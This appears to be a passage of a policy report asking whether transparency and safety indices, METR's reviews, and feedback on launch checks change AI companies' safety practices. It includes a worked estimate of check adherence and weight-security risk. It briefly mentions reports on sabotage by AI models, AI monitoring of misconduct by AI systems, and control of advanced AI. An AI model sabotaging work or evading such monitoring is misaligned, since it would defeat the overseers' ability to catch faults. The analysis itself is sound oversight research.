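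| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | What companies had already published |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies filed for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports filed by seven companies; the index team compiled the other six |

The 21-point rise from 2023 to 2024 is the strongest sign that grading changed something. The indicators stayed the same, but companies' 2024 reports could include information they had never published before. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and attributes much of the rise to these disclosures.

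A company that discloses more to raise its score does become more transparent, but this is weak evidence that it has changed its conduct. For example, several companies used their reports to explain that they did not use human labour to create training data, which required no change in how they worked. The 2024 average also covers only the 14 companies that chose to file reports, out of 19 the researchers contacted. Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, attribute the improvement to the index "in tandem with other interventions". Governments were preparing disclosure rules at the time, so it is unknown how much of the improvement the index itself caused.

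About half of the 17-point fall in 2025 comes from scoring different companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index for the first time, and all four scored low. Without them, the average would have been about 49. The researchers also rewrote the indicators and, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), made several of them harder to meet. A company that disclosed as much as before could therefore have lost points.

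Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, which a change of criteria can't explain. Changes in rank are also informative, because every company faced the same new indicators. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

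Part of the 2024 gain may have lasted only as long as companies cooperated. Mistral filed a report in 2024 but not in 2025, when its score fell by 37 points. Anthropic also stopped filing but lost only 5 points, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Meta filed in both years and still lost 29 points, so missing reports can't fully explain the declines.

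IBM scored 95 in 2025, so companies can disclose far more than the low scorers do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest this may be because large companies want to avoid the bottom but have little to gain from the top. If so, comparison with peers encourages a company to keep up with the others, which may not require much disclosure when the others are also disclosing less.

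### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies on safety itself. The table shows grades from three of the four editions of its AI Safety Index. The 2024 grades come from a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The others come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

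| Company | 2024 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 (score out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F (0.47) |
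| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Several companies did better in winter 2025 than in 2024, but the gains did not continue. Of the eight companies graded in both of the last two editions, one rose, four fell and three stayed the same. Bad publicity did not have a consistent effect either. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for some of the worst grades of winter 2025. By the next summer, Meta had improved slightly and the other two had received failing grades.

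Small changes in these grades mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3 on the usual American scale, so OpenAI's score of 2.28 missed it by 0.02. The grades also depend on the judgment of seven experts, who graded each company in six areas using their own weights, and the institute published only the averages. A different panel could grade the same practices differently, and reviewers may reasonably expect more of a company as its models become more capable.

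The companies' practices are more informative than their grades. By summer 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a company tests for and how it will respond. But the Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to a dangerous level. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the change as a sign that voluntary safety measures are eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

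Companies thus improved their documents while backing away from the promises that could burden them most. Grading may have helped improve the documents, but so may the law, since the frameworks appeared as American and European compliance deadlines approached. An index can also influence companies through legislation. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 transparency index informed the disclosure requirements of the EU's AI Act. If companies disclose more because of that law, the index will have contributed, even if no company cared about its score.

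### METR's review and Anthropic's threshold

In November 2026 a company announced that it had met one of its own safety thresholds, days after an outside reviewer questioned its earlier assessment. The reviewer, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), is a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models. It accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, but they give it model access and free usage, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

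Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up the development of better AI. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the threshold can be met if the company observes or expects improvement at twice the normal pace, automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

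In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
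| 12 August to 29 October | METR examines internal data and interviews Anthropic's staff |
| 26 October | Anthropic files to sell shares to the public and writes that it has not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
| 2 November | Anthropic amends the filing: it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review and a broader assessment |
| 10 November | Anthropic amends the filing again: it has met the threshold |

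The warning of 2 November came three days before METR's publication, so the publication can't have caused it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) had already reported the warning before METR published. METR could still have influenced Anthropic in private, because it had been questioning staff for more than two months by then.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Anthropic had the same data as METR, so it could equally have reached its conclusion alone. If the internal figures showed the acceleration clearly enough, both organisations would have noticed. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of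 METR's conclusions matched his own.

METR and Anthropic also answered different questions. METR estimated how much progress had already sped up. Anthropic based its declaration on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself.

The share sale may also have influenced the timing. A company that sells shares has to tell investors about important risks, and its lawyers have reason to prefer warning them early. Anthropic was still revising the prospectus a week later, when its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 per share.

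METR's report could still have had an effect. Anthropic went from "may imminently meet" to "met" in the eight days around the report's publication, and outside criticism may have made it harder for Anthropic to wait. Dated internal estimates from before and after Anthropic's staff saw METR's draft would be much better evidence than the order of public events. The declaration is also not yet a change in safety practice. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications, which under its policy could include recording critical development work and using AI to watch for misconduct by staff and AI systems.

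### Outreach and respected researchers

METR's reviews resemble outreach visits more than scorecards do, because METR talks to the people responsible and gives them specific advice. Its earlier reviews contain the clearest signs that such advice changes something. In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, as the company had done after an earlier review of its report on sabotage by AI models. METR had assessed both the original and a later version of that report (METR, 2026).

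METR also advised Anthropic in May to report more leading indicators, signs of faster research that appear before better models do. The August report included some, which is consistent with Anthropic taking the advice, although it may have planned to add them anyway. The changes also concern how Anthropic argues that its models are safe, and a better argument makes a model safer only if it changes someone's decision.

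The transparency index had a similar effect on paperwork. In 2024 its researchers spent several months talking with employees at many of the companies, and some companies set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. Wan and colleagues found that companies that engaged more with the index in 2025 scored considerably higher. But companies that are already open may also be the most willing to engage, so the conversations may explain only part of the difference.

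Reviewers depend on the company's permission, which could bias the published record. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review. Anthropic did not veto the review or redact anything, and it has since announced new terms for independent evaluators. But if companies can block critical reviews, the published ones may make both the companies and the reviewers look more successful than they are.

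There is even less evidence for opinion leaders. There seems to be no documented case of a company changing a safety practice because respected colleagues, chosen by its own staff, promoted the change. The closest thing to a natural experiment is a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. Few people in AI have more influence over their colleagues. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would accept embedded outside evaluators on its own but would take the other steps only if the rest of the industry did too. If the head of a company can't commit it to slowing down alone, a respected engineer on one of its teams is unlikely to.

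### Many small choices and one company decision

The clinical averages apply best to AI safety practices that many people repeat often, such as reading transcripts of what a model did in testing instead of relying on its overall score, or running a safety check before each launch. Like clinicians, the staff who do this work usually know what they should do, have too little time, and make the choice often enough for feedback to show a pattern.

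If adherence to a launch check rises by 5 percentage points, about 50 more of every 1,000 launches will include it. The same increase is harder to interpret for a decision that a company makes once, such as whether its board will delay a model until an outside team has tested it. There it could only mean that the chance of a delay rises from, say, 40% to 45%, and nobody could see whether that had happened. Across nine companies, it would change fewer than one decision on average.

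Sample-size calculations for cluster trials lead to the same conclusion. If one company policy determines what happens in all 1,000 launches, the effective sample size is one.

To predict a single decision, it is better to ask who will make it, what they stand to lose and what would change their minds. A company's own record also helps. Four leading companies have weakened their promises to pause, and Anthropic recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This record is a better basis for predicting what these companies will do under competitive pressure than any average from hospitals.

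### A worked estimate for repeated practices

Suppose a company has 50 teams that each launch 20 updates a year, and 40% of those 1,000 launches include a recommended safety check. If feedback had the median or mean effect that Cochrane reports for audit and feedback, 2.7 or 6.2 percentage points, that share would rise to about 43% or 46%.

The value of the extra checking depends on whether each check helps by itself. Suppose a company has 1,000 launches a year, 2% of them have a serious fault, and a check catches half of the faults in the launches it covers. Without feedback, the company checks 40% of launches and catches 4 of its 20 faults a year (1,000 × 40% × 2% × 50%). With feedback, it checks 43% to 46% and catches 4.3 to 4.6. If catching a fault saves $1 million, the improvement would be worth $300,000 to $600,000 a year, less the cost of the feedback and of checking 30 to 60 more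 launches. The company would still miss more than 15 faults a year.

The calculation changes when one omission defeats the purpose. Suppose five teams can each copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief needs only one careless team. If each team follows the security procedure with a probability of 40%, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.4⁵, or 1%. Feedback raises that chance to between 1.5% and 2.1%, so at least one team still fails to follow the procedure about 98% of the time.

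The table compares feedback with two stronger measures. A default means the check runs automatically unless a team switches it off, and a condition of release means the launch system won't accept an update without the check. The 90% and 99% figures are assumptions.

| Measure | Share following the practice | Faults caught per year | Chance that all five teams follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 4.0 | 1% |
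| Feedback, low estimate | 43% | 4.3 | 1.5% |
| Feedback, high estimate | 46% | 4.6 | 2.1% |
| Default | 90% | 9.0 | 59% |
| Condition of release | 99% | 9.9 | 95% |

Teams in one company tend to behave alike, so the last column makes feedback look somewhat weaker than it is. If the five teams always acted together, all of them would follow the procedure 40% of the time without feedback and 43% to 46% of the time with it. Even with feedback, the weights would still be exposed more than half the time, which is unacceptable for a company that wants to keep them secret.

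A company would also struggle to tell whether its feedback had worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 45%, it would need about 3,060 independent launches. With an intracluster correlation of 0.05, its 1,000 launches from 50 teams would count as only about 510 independent ones, so it would need nearly 300 teams of the same size. A rise from 40% to 90% would be obvious within weeks.

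### What defaults and release conditions can and can't do

These figures are a strong reason to build a safety check into the launch process wherever a computer can run it. Staff then don't have to remember the check, and reporting who skipped it matters much less. Persuasion alone isn't enough where a lapse by one team can cause the harm.

However, the clinical evidence gives reason not to assume 90% or 99%. Trials of defaults had inconsistent results. The nearly hard stop in Philadelphia failed to prevent many of the orders it targeted and left some patients without drugs they needed. A software company could do similar harm if a missing check delayed an urgent security fix. It can reduce that risk by letting a named person approve exceptions and recording the reason each time.

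Practices that depend on attention are harder to enforce. A launch system can confirm that someone opened the test transcripts, but not that they read them properly, and staff in a hurry may click through. Feedback may be more useful here as a check on how carefully staff read. The company could plant a few transcripts with known problems and tell each team how many that team found.

A release condition also turns many small choices back into one company decision. Someone senior has to impose it, accept the delays and keep it when a rival launches first. According to the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 assessment, xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its safety thresholds to the decision to release a model, and feedback to its engineers would not create one.

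### Reasons to expect more than the clinical average

AI safety has some advantages over health care. There are few companies, so a reviewer can study each in depth and tailor the advice. METR spent 11 weeks on Anthropic alone, whereas a pharmacist may have 15 minutes with a doctor. A company may also have only a few dozen teams to reach, and a manager can speak to all of them.

AI companies have plenty of room to improve. No company scored above D+ for existential safety, the part of the AI Safety Index that covers plans for controlling very advanced AI. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its models. Clinical feedback works better when baseline performance is low, but clinicians in those trials mostly agreed that the practice was right. A company with a low score may have decided against the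 practice being graded.

AI companies also control their own tools. A hospital often has to buy its record system and wait for the supplier to change it, but an AI company can add a check to its software or an instruction to its AI agents within a day. This is probably the best reason to expect larger effects, though mainly from defaults and release conditions rather than from feedback reports that staff can ignore.

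### Reasons to expect less

Competition is the most serious obstacle to anything that slows a company down. An AI company that delays a model may lose customers, whereas a doctor who prescribes fewer antibiotics doesn't lose patients to a rival within weeks. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Investors may then welcome feedback showing that research is accelerating, even when the acceleration crosses a safety threshold.

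There is also less agreement than in medicine that the recommended methods work. Most clinical trials promote treatments that other trials have already tested in patients. Expert reviewers for the AI Safety Index questioned two leading ways of finding out what a model is doing, interpretability (studying its internal workings) and reading its written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". In the worked example, if the check caught one fault in ten instead of half, feedback would prevent only about 0.06 to 0.12 faults a year, and making the check a condition of release would prevent just over one. A company would do better to find out how many faults a practice catches before promoting it.

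There is also no agreed measure of success. METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold, while the company had so far written only that it might do so soon. Clinicians also dispute their figures, but they can usually check whether a patient received a given drug.

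The repeated practices are easier to measure. A company can track the share of launches that included the check, and have someone outside the team review a random sample to see whether staff did it properly. Feedback could plausibly raise that share by 3 to 6 percentage points, but no gain is also a realistic possibility, as in about a quarter of the clinical results. The effects of programmes that worked in trials have also tended to shrink when organisations ran them widely and cheaply, so a company that plans to email every team a dashboard should expect the lower end of that range.
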